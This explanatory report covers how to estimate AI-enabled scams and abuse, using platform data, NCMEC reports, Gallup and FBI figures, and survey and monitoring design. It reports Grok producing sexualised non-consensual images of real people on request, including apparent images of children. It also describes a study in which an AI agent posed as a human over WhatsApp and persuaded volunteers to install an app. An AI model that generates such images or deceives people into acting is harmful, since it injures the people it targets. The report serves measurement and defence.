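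Even a low prevalence can mean many views of harmful content. On a platform with 10 billion views a day, a prevalence of 0.05% means 5 million views of banned content. Estimating how many people the platform exposed to harm therefore requires the number of views as well as the share. A measure based on views of posts can't cover encrypted messages.

The best-known figures for WhatsApp are counts of banned accounts. Meta announced in August 2025 that it had removed more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year. It also said it had caught accounts before the scam centres could use them, so the total mixes accounts used to cheat people with accounts that never sent a message. A gang that opens several new accounts after each ban can also add to the count without cheating more people. Meta can ban an account without knowing whether the scammer used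 AI, so the 6.8 million can't be turned into a figure for AI-enabled fraud.

Some of Meta's internal estimates became public in November 2025, when Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on company documents. According to Reuters, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. One document estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, or roughly four for each of the around 3.5 billion people who use Meta's apps daily.

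Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. The objection is plausible, and the $16 billion also covers illegal gambling and banned medical products. Reuters reported a narrower estimate of about $7 billion a year from the higher-risk scam advertisements. Both sums are Meta's advertising revenue, so they don't measure victims' losses. A scammer might spend $1,000 on advertising and take $100 or $100,000 from the people who respond. The documents don't separate advertisements made with AI from the rest, and fake investment offers were common before image generators.

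The documents also show that Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. If so, an outsider who counted only the reports Meta upheld would have found about 4,000 a week. The victims had noticed and reported the fraud, but the cases were lost at the final filter, recording. The company can easily measure cases lost this way, unlike those missed because nobody recognised a voice clone.

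### The posts that researchers may collect

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data. Meta and TikTok mainly do this through research interfaces for searching and retrieving posts. To test these interfaces, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access*, set up accounts that posed as ordinary users and recorded every post the platforms recommended. They collected more than 4,000 posts from TikTok during the 2024 US election campaign and from Instagram before the German election of February 2025. When they searched for the same posts through the interfaces, they found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

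The two shortfalls seem to have different causes. Meta's older rules gave researchers full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the Instagram posts came from smaller accounts. Meta has since lowered the threshold, first to 1,000 followers and then, in November 2025, to 100. The current rule would exclude only about 2.5% of the posts, so the 50% figure is out of date for Instagram. It may have been too pessimistic even for the period of the study because, according to the paper, Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers two months before the Instagram collection began.

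TikTok's shortfall is harder to fix. When Bekavac and Mayer checked the TikTok posts again in March 2025, four to eight months after collecting them, 23% had disappeared, which accounts for nearly all of the missing quarter. Users had deleted some of the posts or made their accounts private, and TikTok had removed others. In most of the checks, at least a third of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays, and some had passed a million.

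Posts that disappear are more likely than others to be harmful, since breaking the rules is one reason for removal. New posts can also take up to two days to reach TikTok's research interface and up to four days to reach Meta's, if the account is new. A scam advertisement or fake video that a platform removes within hours may never appear in these interfaces. Researchers also have to delete their own copies of posts that have since vanished. They will therefore find fewer fakes on platforms that are better at removing them, although people may have seen those fakes before they were removed.

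Several other gaps matter for AI in particular. TikTok's interface excludes posts by users under 18, which made up only 0.6% of the sample but would matter a lot in a study of deepfakes in schools. Neither interface covers livestreams or posts that expire after a day. Instagram also sends users' browsers data fields that researchers don't receive, with names such as "gen_ai_detection_method". Bekavac and Mayer inferred from these names that Meta has checked whether posts were made with AI, but Meta would have to confirm this. If they are right, Meta has a large set of AI labels that could greatly improve estimates for public posts.

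The audit used politically focused accounts, and the losses might differ for fraud or harassment. It also covers only posts that the platforms recommend to strangers, whereas the legal duty applies to publicly accessible data in general.

The DSA does not open private messages to researchers. Its preamble excludes private messaging between a limited number of people from the definition of an online platform, though public groups and open channels can count. The European Commission added WhatsApp to its list of very large platforms in January 2026 because of its Channels feature, which anyone can follow, and stated that private messaging remained excluded. Under a separate provision, vetted researchers can apply for data that isn't public, such as a platform's internal figures on scam reports. A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, and WhatsApp could truthfully say this about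 the content of encrypted chats. Researchers who need that content have to ask users for it through data donation.

### Grok's public and private images

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results as public replies. This kind of abuse usually happens in private, so the public replies made it unusually easy to count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

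The 3 million images that the campaign group counted as sexualised were 65% of the total, whereas the study of 50,041 public Grok conversations confirmed non-consensual sexual images in only 2.9%. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The campaign group included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and did not check whether they showed real people or whether those people had consented. The study of conversations counted only cases in which a user had explicitly asked for a non-consensual sexual image. The 3 million images therefore do not represent 3 million victims, and the 2.9% is not evidence that almost all the images were harmless.

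Both figures leave out images people made privately. Grok also has its own app and website, where only the user and xAI, the company behind Grok, can see a picture unless the user shares it. AI Forensics, a European research group, recovered around 800 images and videos from links created by users of the app and website, and found material much more explicit than on X. The links can't be used to estimate how common such material was, because people create them only for pictures they want to keep or share.

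In January, X restricted image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, but people could still use the separate app. If some of the abuse moved to the app, a count of public posts would overstate the drop in abuse, and only xAI could check its logs to see whether this happened.

### A million reports, mostly from one company

American companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Companies can tag a report as connected to generative AI. NCMEC received about 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Reports rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, but AI-related abuse may not have grown that much.

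Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned material it had collected from outside sources to train its AI models. Amazon was looking for matches with known abuse images, so it mostly found existing pictures rather than AI-generated ones. The tag was accurate in that the reports concerned an AI company's training data, but these weren't AI-enabled harms, because nobody had used AI to commit the abuse. Amazon also said it had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, so some matches may have been false.

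Reports from companies other than Amazon may have risen or fallen, depending on Amazon's exact share. If Amazon sent 90% of a million reports, the other 100,000 would be about 50% more than the 2024 total. If it sent 95%, the other 50,000 would be 25% fewer. An analyst needs the number of reports from each company and the reason for each tag, because an offender who makes abusive images with AI requires a different response from a company that finds an old photograph in a dataset.

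The CyberTipline's overall total has also fallen for reasons unrelated to the amount of abuse, from 36.2 million reports in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral image. Counted as separate incidents, the 2024 total was 29.2 million, still 7 million below 2023. NCMEC linked some of the remaining drop to end-to-end encryption, which Meta had begun to switch on by default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023. Meta could no longer scan the encrypted chats for known images, so it would have reported fewer of them even if people had sent just as many.

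## Combining sources into a range

Gallup's survey implies that scammers who used AI took money from about 1.8 million American adults in 2025. In the same year, the FBI's complaint centre received 22,364 complaints that mention AI. Neither figure is right as it stands, but an analyst who works out why they differ so much can use both to estimate a range.

The question needs fixed terms before sources can be combined. Mengesha and colleagues suggest stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. In that form, the question is how many of the US adults whom scammers contacted in 2025 personally lost money to a scammer who used AI. This leaves out businesses, children, and people who hung up on a fake call. Someone who lost money twice counts once.

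### From 1.8 million victims to 22,364 complaints

| Step | Figure | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who say a scammer took their money | 15.1 million | Measured by survey |
| Share of scams that involved AI | 12% | Measured for 472 scams against anyone in a household, assumed to be the same for personal victims |
| Victims of AI-involved scams | 1,812,000 | Calculated |
| Share who told federal law enforcement | 7% | Measured for all scams, assumed to be the same for AI scams |
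| AI complaints the FBI should have | 127,000 | Assumes that every report reached the complaint centre and mentioned AI |
| AI complaints the FBI has | 22,364 | Counted |

The survey figure is 81 times the complaint figure. Most of that gap, a factor of 14, arises because 93% of victims never tell federal law enforcement. Even after adjusting for this underreporting, the FBI has only 18% of the expected AI complaints, which leaves a factor of 5.7.

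Part of the remainder is unrelated to AI. If 7% of 15.1 million victims had reported, the FBI would have about 1,057,000 complaints from them. It counted 452,868 complaints as cyber-enabled fraud, which equals the total for 16 of its 26 crime types. Gallup's respondents may have overstated how often they reported, or gone to another federal agency. The 7% is also based on about 33 people, but even 4%, the bottom of its margin of error, would imply about 600,000 complaints.

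The AI complaints in those same 16 types add up to 9,983, or 2.2% of the fraud complaints. The other 12,381 concern something else, such as harassment, or have no crime type in the FBI's tables. Counting them makes the gap look smaller than it is. The whole gap breaks down like this:

| Source of the difference | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Most victims don't tell federal law enforcement | × 14.3 |
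| The FBI has fewer fraud complaints than the survey implies | × 2.3 |
| 2.2% of fraud complaints mention AI, against 12% of scams in the survey | × 5.4 |
| The 22,364 includes complaints outside the fraud types | ÷ 2.2 |
| Combined | × 81 |

### Why 12% in one source is 2.2% in the other

Gallup prompted people about AI, but the FBI doesn't. If prompting doubles the number of mentions, as the checklist did in the Consumer Reports surveys, it would explain a factor of 2 in the 5.4-fold difference.

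Wrong guesses could explain much of the rest. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 Americans. Actors recorded half of the calls, and software generated the other half from the same scripts. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI calls and "AI" for five of the eight human calls. The reported accuracy of 37.5% can't be compared directly with guessing because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Their more careful analysis found that listeners had almost no ability to tell the two apart.

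If victims suspected AI equally often whether or not a scammer had used it, the 12% would contain no information about how often scammers use it. Real victims have more evidence than a 15-second clip, since some saw a faulty video or later heard the truth from the police. If half of the people who ticked AI were wrong, that would explain another factor of 2. Prompting and wrong guesses would then together explain a factor of 4 out of the 5.4, although both factors of 2 are assumptions.

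The FBI accepts complaints from businesses and foreign complainants. Neither group belongs in a count of US adults, and removing them would widen the gap rather than narrow it. Removing businesses would change the count little, because only 135 AI complaints concern business email compromise. If a tenth of the AI complaints came from abroad, removing them would widen the gap from 81-fold to 90-fold. The FBI also warns that some people file more than once.

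People with large losses are more likely to complain. The average loss in an AI complaint is about $39,900, nine times the $4,371 that Gallup found among all victims. But loss size doesn't explain the shortfall in AI complaints unless AI scams cause much smaller losses than other scams. About a quarter of the victims in Gallup's survey lost $2,000 or more, and 20% of that group told the FTC or federal law enforcement. If AI scams follow the same pattern, and law enforcement receives its usual share of these reports, the victims with large losses alone should have produced about 49,000 AI complaints, more than twice the number the FBI received.

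### A range for the number of victims

Mengesha and colleagues describe uncertainty with a factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value is probably (with 95% confidence) between half and double the central estimate. Three factors apply to the 1.8 million:

| Quantity | Central value | Factor | Victims if only this one changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who lost money to a scam | 15.1 million | 1.4 | 1.3 to 2.5 million |
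| Share who say that AI was involved | 12% | 1.3 | 1.4 to 2.4 million |
| True AI scams for each "yes" answer | 1 | 4 | 0.45 to 7.2 million |

The 1.3 comes from Gallup's sampling error. The 1.4 is a judgment that allows for false answers and for victims being more or less willing than others to take the survey. The 4 is also a judgment. If only one in four victims of AI scams recognised the AI, and nobody else suspected it, the true number would be four times as high. If three in four "yes" answers were mistakes or described scams that used AI only as bait, and no victim missed any AI, the true number would be a quarter as high.

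Multiplying the three factors gives 7.3, but that would be right only if all three errors ran the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, and for quantities that multiply together the rule is:

**ln(total factor) = √[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 4)²]**

The total factor is 4.3, which gives a range of about 425,000 to 7.7 million victims. Mengesha and colleagues calculate their ranges by drawing thousands of random values in a simulation, but for a simple product the formula gives the same answer. They also recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and this one spans a factor of 18.

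A bigger survey would barely narrow the range, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how "yes" answers relate to what scammers did. Even with no uncertainty in the first two rows, the total factor would fall only from 4.3 to 4.

Which part of the range is right depends on the kind of AI use in question. A victim has some chance of noticing a cloned voice or a fake video, but AI-written text is harder to spot. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scam operations, most of them trafficked workers. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. A victim who received fluent messages from an affectionate stranger would have little reason to tick "AI or a deepfake".

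Email data give a rough measure of how much AI use victims miss. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam emails in April 2025 and at least 14% of business email compromise emails, according to Columbia Engineering. Only 0.5% of complaints to the FBI about business email compromise mention AI. The two groups differ, because Barracuda's software caught the emails in the study, while the complaints describe attacks that got through. Even so, the gap suggests that the true number of victims is in the upper part of the range if AI-written text is counted.

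Any estimate of AI fraud victims based on FBI complaints depends on how many victims complain and how many of those mention AI. If 3% of fraud victims complained, as the FBI's 452,868 complaints and Gallup's count of 15.1 million victims imply, the 9,983 AI fraud complaints represent about 333,000 victims. If only a quarter of the complainants whose scams involved AI mentioned it, the figure would be 1.3 million. Neither figure is an independent check on Gallup's survey, because the 3% is based on its count of victims.

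### Why the range for dollars is wider

The same calculation for money takes 12% of Gallup's $67.8 billion total, which gives $8.1 billion in AI-involved losses, compared with $893 million in the FBI's complaints. The FBI's AI complaints cover about 1% of the estimated victims but 11% of the estimated losses, because people who complain have lost much more than people who don't.

The dollar estimate needs two more factors. One is for the average loss, which Gallup puts between $2,055 and $7,725, a factor of about 1.9 either side of the middle. The other allows for AI scams costing victims more or less than other scams. In the FBI's data, the average loss per AI complaint is about twice the average for all complaints, so a factor of 2 is reasonable. Combining these with the factor of 4.3 for the number of victims gives a total factor of 5.6 and a range of $1.4 billion to $46 billion. The top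 is about 32 times the bottom, compared with 18 times for the number of victims.

At the upper end, scams involving AI would account for two-thirds of all the money Americans lost to scams. The middle estimate of $8.1 billion is also less certain than it looks, because only about 36 of the personal victims in Gallup's sample would have ticked AI. If one of them had lost $200,000, that loss alone, projected to the whole country, would exceed $8.1 billion.

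### How much of the loss AI added

Both ranges describe losses in which AI played some part. To get the counterfactual losses, an analyst needs the uplift, meaning the losses with AI divided by the losses the same criminals would have caused without it. The added share follows directly:

**share of AI-involved losses that AI added = 1 − 1 ÷ uplift**

Uplift is the product of the factors by which AI raises the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per victim. An uplift of 1 means AI added no losses, and an uplift of 2 means it added half of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines the factor for attempts as the number of criminals times the attempts each makes when AI is available, divided by the same product when it is not. For the invented kidnapping gang that bought cloning software, attempts rose by a factor of 1.67 and the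 success rate by 1.5, so the uplift was 2.5 and AI added 60% of the losses.

The most direct evidence on success comes from an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. For seven days, 22 volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%, a ratio of about 2.5.

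That is a striking result, but the trial was very small. The percentages correspond to about ten people who agreed to the AI's request and four who agreed to the human's. If three people had refused the AI and three more had agreed to the human's request, there would have been no difference. The two partners also recommended different apps, and Gressel and colleagues point out that their human partners had neither the months of practice nor the threats that drive workers in scam compounds. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. According to the insiders, senior staff handle that final stage because it is too important to delegate.

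The experiment also tested an AI that ran the whole relationship, which most gangs weren't yet using. Insiders described only workers who copied text in and out of ChatGPT and some pilots that automated the opening messages, and they said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models. An uplift of 2.5 is therefore probably too high for 2025, though much stronger models have since replaced the two in the trial, and model prices are falling.

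Experiments with phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a link, suggest a smaller effect. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails with four levels of personal detail. People said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, and each extra level raised the odds by about 28%. If that increase applied evenly around the average, the share would rise from about 29% at the lowest level to 46% at the highest, a ratio of 1.6. Because all of the emails were AI-written, this measures the effect of personal detail, which AI makes easier to add, rather than the effect of using AI instead of a human writer. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with real phishing emails, and participants gave them average realism scores of 4.17 and 3.77 respectively. Neither study measured whether anybody lost money.

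The largest figure comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told senators that scams with visible payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. The ratio is 4.5, but it can't be read as the effect of AI. By the same method, scams that bought ready-made phishing kits were 688 times more effective in dollar terms than ordinary scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Large, well-run operations buy every kind of tool, so much of the 4.5 probably reflects which scams buy AI. However, some of the "other" scams surely paid for AI with a credit card, which could make the ratio understate the effect of AI.

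*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is at the low end of the range. It studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found little disruption from generative AI. The main effects were in areas already heavily automated, such as social media bots, and in some romance scams. The study deliberately leaves out serious organised crime groups, which run the scam compounds, so its findings apply less to the costliest frauds than to small operators. The email study's lead author likewise told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategy.

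| Uplift | Basis | Share that AI added | Added losses out of $8.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Assumed, for AI that mainly tidies up text | 9% | $0.7 billion |
| 1.6 | *Engineered Persuasion*, personal detail | 38% | $3.1 billion |
| 2.5 | Gressel and colleagues, AI against human partners | 60% | $4.9 billion |
| 4.5 | Burns Koven, probably inflated | 78% | $6.3 billion |

These rows cover success rates or revenue, but none measures how much AI raised the number of attempts nationwide. More attempts may also bring diminishing returns. Gallup found that 41% of adults already face an attempted scam every day, and someone who ignores five scam texts a week will probably ignore ten.

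If uplifts from 1.1 to 2.5 are plausible for 2025, combining them with the range for AI-involved losses gives added losses of roughly $0.3 billion to $14 billion. That is a 50-fold range, which passes Mengesha and colleagues' test. But the calculation leaves out displacement. If a gang moved its workers to AI-assisted romance scams from another fraud that was making money, the net added loss would be smaller, possibly close to zero. Nobody has measured how often gangs do this.

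### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases appear on none of the lists. Ecologists use it to count animals. For example, they might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 80 fish and find marks on 20, they infer that the 100 marked fish are about a quarter of the population, so the lake holds about 400.

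Suppose the police in one city know of 200 cloned-voice scams, the city's banks know of 300, and 30 cases appear on both lists. The police list contains 10% of the banks' cases, so it probably contains about 10% of all cases:

**total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both = 200 × 300 ÷ 30 = 2,000**

The two lists contain 470 different cases, so about 1,530 would be on neither. Because only 30 cases are on both lists, chance alone could move the estimated total of 2,000 to anywhere between about 1,400 and 2,600.

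The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. If banks urge their customers to call the police, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. With 60 shared cases, the estimate would be 1,000. If victims tell one organisation and then give up, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, reaching 6,000 with 10 shared cases.

Gallup's data can be used to test the assumption that reporting to one agency doesn't make a victim more likely to report to another, because the survey also found victims who reported to nobody. Out of every 1,000 scams, victims reported 100 to the FTC, 70 to federal law enforcement, and 130 to at least one of them, so about 40 went to both. Capture-recapture on the two lists alone would give an estimate of 100 × 70 ÷ 40 = 175 scams, when the true number was 1,000. Allowing for rounding in the published percentages, the estimate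 would be between 140 and 250. People who complain to one federal agency are far more likely than other victims to complain to another, so capture-recapture on two federal complaint lists would miss at least three-quarters of the scams.

Lists that collect cases in unrelated ways, such as a bank's fraud files and a set of scam texts that phone customers reported, would work better. The estimate would still exclude anyone who had no chance of being on either list, such as victims who never realise they were cheated. Each missed match between the lists also introduces error by pushing the estimate up. For example, an analyst may miss a shared case if the police write "Deborah" and the bank writes "Debbie".

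### How much hidden harm would change the verdict

In a break-even analysis, researchers start with a conclusion, work out how much hidden harm would overturn it, and then judge whether that much could plausibly exist. This way, they don't have to estimate the hidden harm itself.

The verdict that AI was involved in less than a tenth of scam losses is weak. The $893 million in AI complaints is about 5% of the $17.7 billion in losses that the FBI counts as cyber-enabled fraud, so the verdict is wrong if victims overlooked one dollar of AI-involved loss for every dollar they attributed to AI. If a quarter of the investment losses in those complaints came from scams that used AI only as bait, and those losses are excluded, victims would have to have overlooked $1.40 for every remaining dollar. The evidence from emails and scam compounds suggests that they overlook more than that.

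A "small" verdict about added losses is harder to overturn. At an uplift of 2.5, AI would have to be involved in 17% of all scam losses to have added a tenth of them, and at an uplift of 1.6 it would have to be involved in 27%. At an uplift of 1.1, AI would have added only 9% even if every scammer used it, so hidden use could not overturn the verdict. Someone defending a "small" verdict should therefore argue about the uplift, which can't be measured by counting AI use more accurately.

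The same test applies to alarming claims. For AI to have added half of all scam losses, it would have to be involved in 83% of them at an uplift of 2.5. At an uplift of 1.6 the claim is impossible, because AI could add at most 38% of losses.

### Which conclusions hold at every plausible rate

| Conclusion about US adults in 2025 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Complaints that mention AI miss most victims of AI-involved scams | Yes, unless more than 97% of the people who told Gallup that AI was involved were wrong |
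| AI-involved scams took money from at least 200,000 adults | Yes. With all three errors at their lowest, the figure is about 250,000 |
| AI-involved losses were above $1 billion | Probably. The range starts at $1.4 billion, but if every factor were at its lowest, the survey would give only $0.3 billion |
| AI was involved in a minority of scams | Not established, because scammers use AI for text that victims can't recognise |
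| AI added at least $1 billion in losses | Not established. It depends on the uplift and on displacement |
| AI added less than a tenth of all scam losses | Not established, although the central estimates support it |

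## Designing better monitoring

A statistics office or research group with a small budget can't close every gap in the data, so it should start from a decision the data would inform. Suppose a regulator is considering making banks hold first-time transfers for a day, and would do so if scammers who used AI took money from more than 0.5% of adults in a year, or if the rate doubled from that level. The office then knows the smallest rate and change that matter. It also knows to count people who lost money, whatever channel the scammer used, because even a precise count of fake videos on X wouldn't help the regulator decide.

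The office also has to measure more than once. An April 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how fraud changed after Britain launched a fraud strategy in May 2023. In June 2023, fraud was 13% lower than a year earlier. It was 16% lower in December and 10% lower the following March, but 7% higher in June 2024 and 19% higher in September. An evaluation in March 2024 would have suggested that the strategy had worked, and one that September would have suggested that it had failed. Neither conclusion would be reliable, because the first fall came only a month after the launch and nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without the strategy.

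### How many people to survey

A repeated victim survey best suits the regulator's question because it covers private channels and has a clear denominator, the adult population. The 0.5% threshold is realistic, since about 0.7% of adults in Gallup's survey lost money to a scam they thought involved AI.

At a rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 600 people has a 95% chance of including at least one victim, but one victim is a poor basis for an estimate. Detecting a change takes many more people. The number needed in each of two waves is:

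**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two waves. The 1.96 sets the chance of announcing a change when nothing has changed at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. For a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, the formula gives about 4,700 people per wave, with around 23 victims expected in the first wave and 47 in the second.

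Researchers also weight their samples to match the population, which makes the results noisier. Gallup's 472 scam cases give the same margin of error as a simple random sample of about 355, so a similar survey needs about 1.33 times as many people as a simple random sample would.

| Aim, for a harm that affects 0.5% of adults | Simple random sample | Weighted panel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within half either way (0.25% to 0.75%) | 3,100 | 4,100 |
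| Estimate the rate to within a fifth either way | 19,100 | 25,400 |
| Detect a doubling, to 1% | 4,700 per wave | 6,200 per wave |
| Detect a rise of half, to 0.75% | 15,600 per wave | 20,700 per wave |
| Detect a rise of a fifth, to 0.6% | 85,900 per wave | 114,000 per wave |

Two surveys the size of Gallup's, with 5,173 people each, would miss a doubling about 28% of the time. Almost no budget would cover surveys large enough to detect a 20% rise. The cheapest way to get a bigger sample is to add a few questions to a large existing survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2017 fraud survey reached 51,200 adults, and two waves of that size could detect a rise of about 30%.

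These figures assume that everyone answers correctly. If 0.5% of people who weren't harmed say that they were, the survey will find about 1% in the first wave and 1.5% in the second, so a doubling will look like a 50% increase. Detecting that increase would take 7,800 people per wave in a simple random sample instead of 4,700. If nobody reports harm by mistake but half of the victims don't realise that AI was involved, it would take 9,400.

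### Questions that reduce wrong answers

Researchers can estimate the rate of careless answers by adding a made-up scam to the survey's list of options. If 0.4% of respondents say it happened to them, a similar share of respondents may have carelessly said yes to the question about cloned voices. Interviewing the same people every six months also helps, because the interviewer can ask only about the time since the last interview. People are then less likely to report a three-year-old scam as a recent one.

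Questions about AI should focus on what victims saw and heard. Few people can judge whether a scammer used AI, but most will know whether they heard a voice they took for a relative's, whether they saw the scammer's face move on video, and whether the scammer was selling an AI product. Researchers can then ask whether victims suspected AI and why, because being told by the police is much better evidence than thinking the voice sounded flat.

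Survey questions have to keep the same wording from wave to wave, because changing them can change the results. Consumer Reports' switch to a checklist seems to have doubled the share of people who reported a digital scam. When new technology makes the old wording obsolete, the office can give half of the sample the old questions and the other half the new ones for one wave. The difference between the halves measures the effect of the wording, and the office can use it to adjust the earlier figures.

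### Checking a subsample

The largest uncertainty in the estimate of 1.8 million American victims was how well victims' beliefs matched what scammers did. Checking the evidence for a small number of cases can reduce this uncertainty, which a bigger survey can't do.

Suppose a survey of 10,000 adults finds 600 scam victims, of whom 70 think that the scammer used AI and 530 don't. Investigators ask all 70, and a random 106 of the other 530, for their recordings, pictures and messages. They find AI in 35 of the 70 cases and 16 of the 106. Each of the 106 represents five people, so the estimate for the whole group of 600 is:

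**35 + 16 × 5 = 115 victims, or 19%**

The victims' own answers would have given 12%. Chance in the selection of the 106 could move the estimate to anywhere between about 13% and 25%, a factor of roughly 1.4 either way. Using 1.4 instead of 4 in the calculation for the United States would cut the total uncertainty from a factor of 4.3 to about 1.7. The range around a central estimate of 1.8 million victims would then be roughly 1 million to 3 million, instead of 425,000 to 7.7 million.

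This only works if people still have the evidence. Suppose 40% of each group kept nothing, and investigators find AI in the remaining cases at the same rate as before. The overall share involving AI is then 12% if none of the cases without evidence involved AI, and 52% if all of them did. An office that drops these cases and publishes 19% is assuming that they resemble the others, which is doubtful for phone calls because few people record a call before they know it's a scam.

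Investigators should be able to record "can't tell" as a result, and should publish how often they do. For written messages they may have to record it nearly every time, because a short text seldom contains enough evidence to show whether a chatbot helped to write it. An office could reasonably limit its verified figure to voices, pictures and video, as long as the table's title says so.

### A panel of donors and a block of phone numbers

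A standing data donation panel would show what people receive, including messages they never recognised as scams. Past donation studies recruited people in particular villages or through volunteers. If an office invites people who have already taken its survey, it can compare the answers of those who agree with the answers of those who refuse. If people who lost money were half as likely to donate, for example, the office could give their messages more weight.

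Even so, the panel represents only adults who use the service and are willing to share. If 10% of a 6,200-person survey agree, the panel has 620 members. When a panel of n people produces no cases, the true rate among people like them is probably below about 3 ÷ n (the rule of three). For 620 donors that is 0.5%, so a panel that finds no cases can only just rule out the rate at which the regulator would act.

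Donors should share whole conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) explains that a request for money or secrecy is often suspicious because of its timing, so software that checks messages one at a time can miss a long scam. The paper's system uses a running summary to judge the whole conversation, and it made six mistakes in a test on 278 conversations. An office could host the models on its own computers, which would keep most of the donated material away from outside companies. But the system detects scams, not the use of AI. Among thousands of ordinary family chats, even a 2% error rate would also produce more false alarms than real scams.

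Donors' friends and relatives have not agreed to take part, so the software should remove their details before a conversation leaves the phone. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to do this for transcripts of phone calls. The mildest replaces names and numbers with placeholders. A stronger method sends only counts, such as how many names or bank card numbers each sentence contained, and another uses a small AI model on the user's device to write a one-line summary without personal details. The more a method removes, the harder it becomes to recognise a scam. All of these methods start from a transcript, which can't show whether a voice was synthetic. An office that wants to verify voice clones needs the audio, which identifies the speaker.

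A network of honeypot phone numbers costs less and raises fewer privacy problems. It measures how callers choose numbers, so the denominator is phone lines. The office should keep several kinds of numbers. Numbers that nobody has ever used receive calls from callers who dial at random. Numbers that the phone company took back from former customers may still be on old marketing lists, and numbers posted in fake classified advertisements attract callers who collect numbers from the web. Comparing the calls to each group shows which of these methods callers use.

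If a honeypot of 1,000 unused phone lines records no cloned-voice calls in a year, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three calls per 1,000 lines. Applied to one line for each of the 267 million American adults, that is up to 800,000 calls a year from people dialling at random, so a honeypot that records none can't rule out a large number of calls. It also doesn't measure calls from people who choose their targets, such as a man who looks for a mother with a daughter. Honeypots are best for discovering mass campaigns early, because the office has the full recording within minutes.

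### Common questions on complaint forms

Changing a complaint form costs much less than running a survey. The FTC's form already has separate questions about the type of fraud, the payment method and how the scammer made contact. According to GAO, the FBI's IC3 form has no list of scam types, so analysts work out the type from what victims write. The form asks for payment details as specific as the address of a cryptocurrency machine, but it limits the description of the incident to 3,500 characters and has no question about AI.

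The US Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026) tells victims that extensive detail about the scam's story is "not helpful". This is sensible advice for tracing money, because detectives need account numbers more than a description of a voice. But victims who follow it may leave out the detail that would have qualified their complaint for an AI label. If many victims use the guide, the number of AI complaints could fall in 2026 for that reason alone.

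Adding a list of crime types isn't a simple solution. The FBI used to have one, and officials told GAO that people mostly chose the wrong type, which could send complaints to the wrong investigators. Victims are more reliable about facts than about categories, so these fields would be a better start:

| Field | Answers | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Call, text, email, direct message, public post or advertisement, website, in person | Separates scams that began in public from those that began in private |
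| Later contact | The same list, with several answers allowed | Shows moves such as one from an advertisement to WhatsApp |
| AI suspected | Voice, picture, video, written messages, none, don't know, and the reason | Separates kinds of AI use and strong evidence from guesses |
| AI as bait | Whether the scammer offered an AI product or investment | Lets analysts remove scams that only advertised AI |
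| Evidence kept | Recording, voicemail, original files, messages, none | Gives investigators a list from which to draw a subsample |
| Other reports | Bank, police, other agency, with reference numbers | Lets analysts find duplicates and compare lists |

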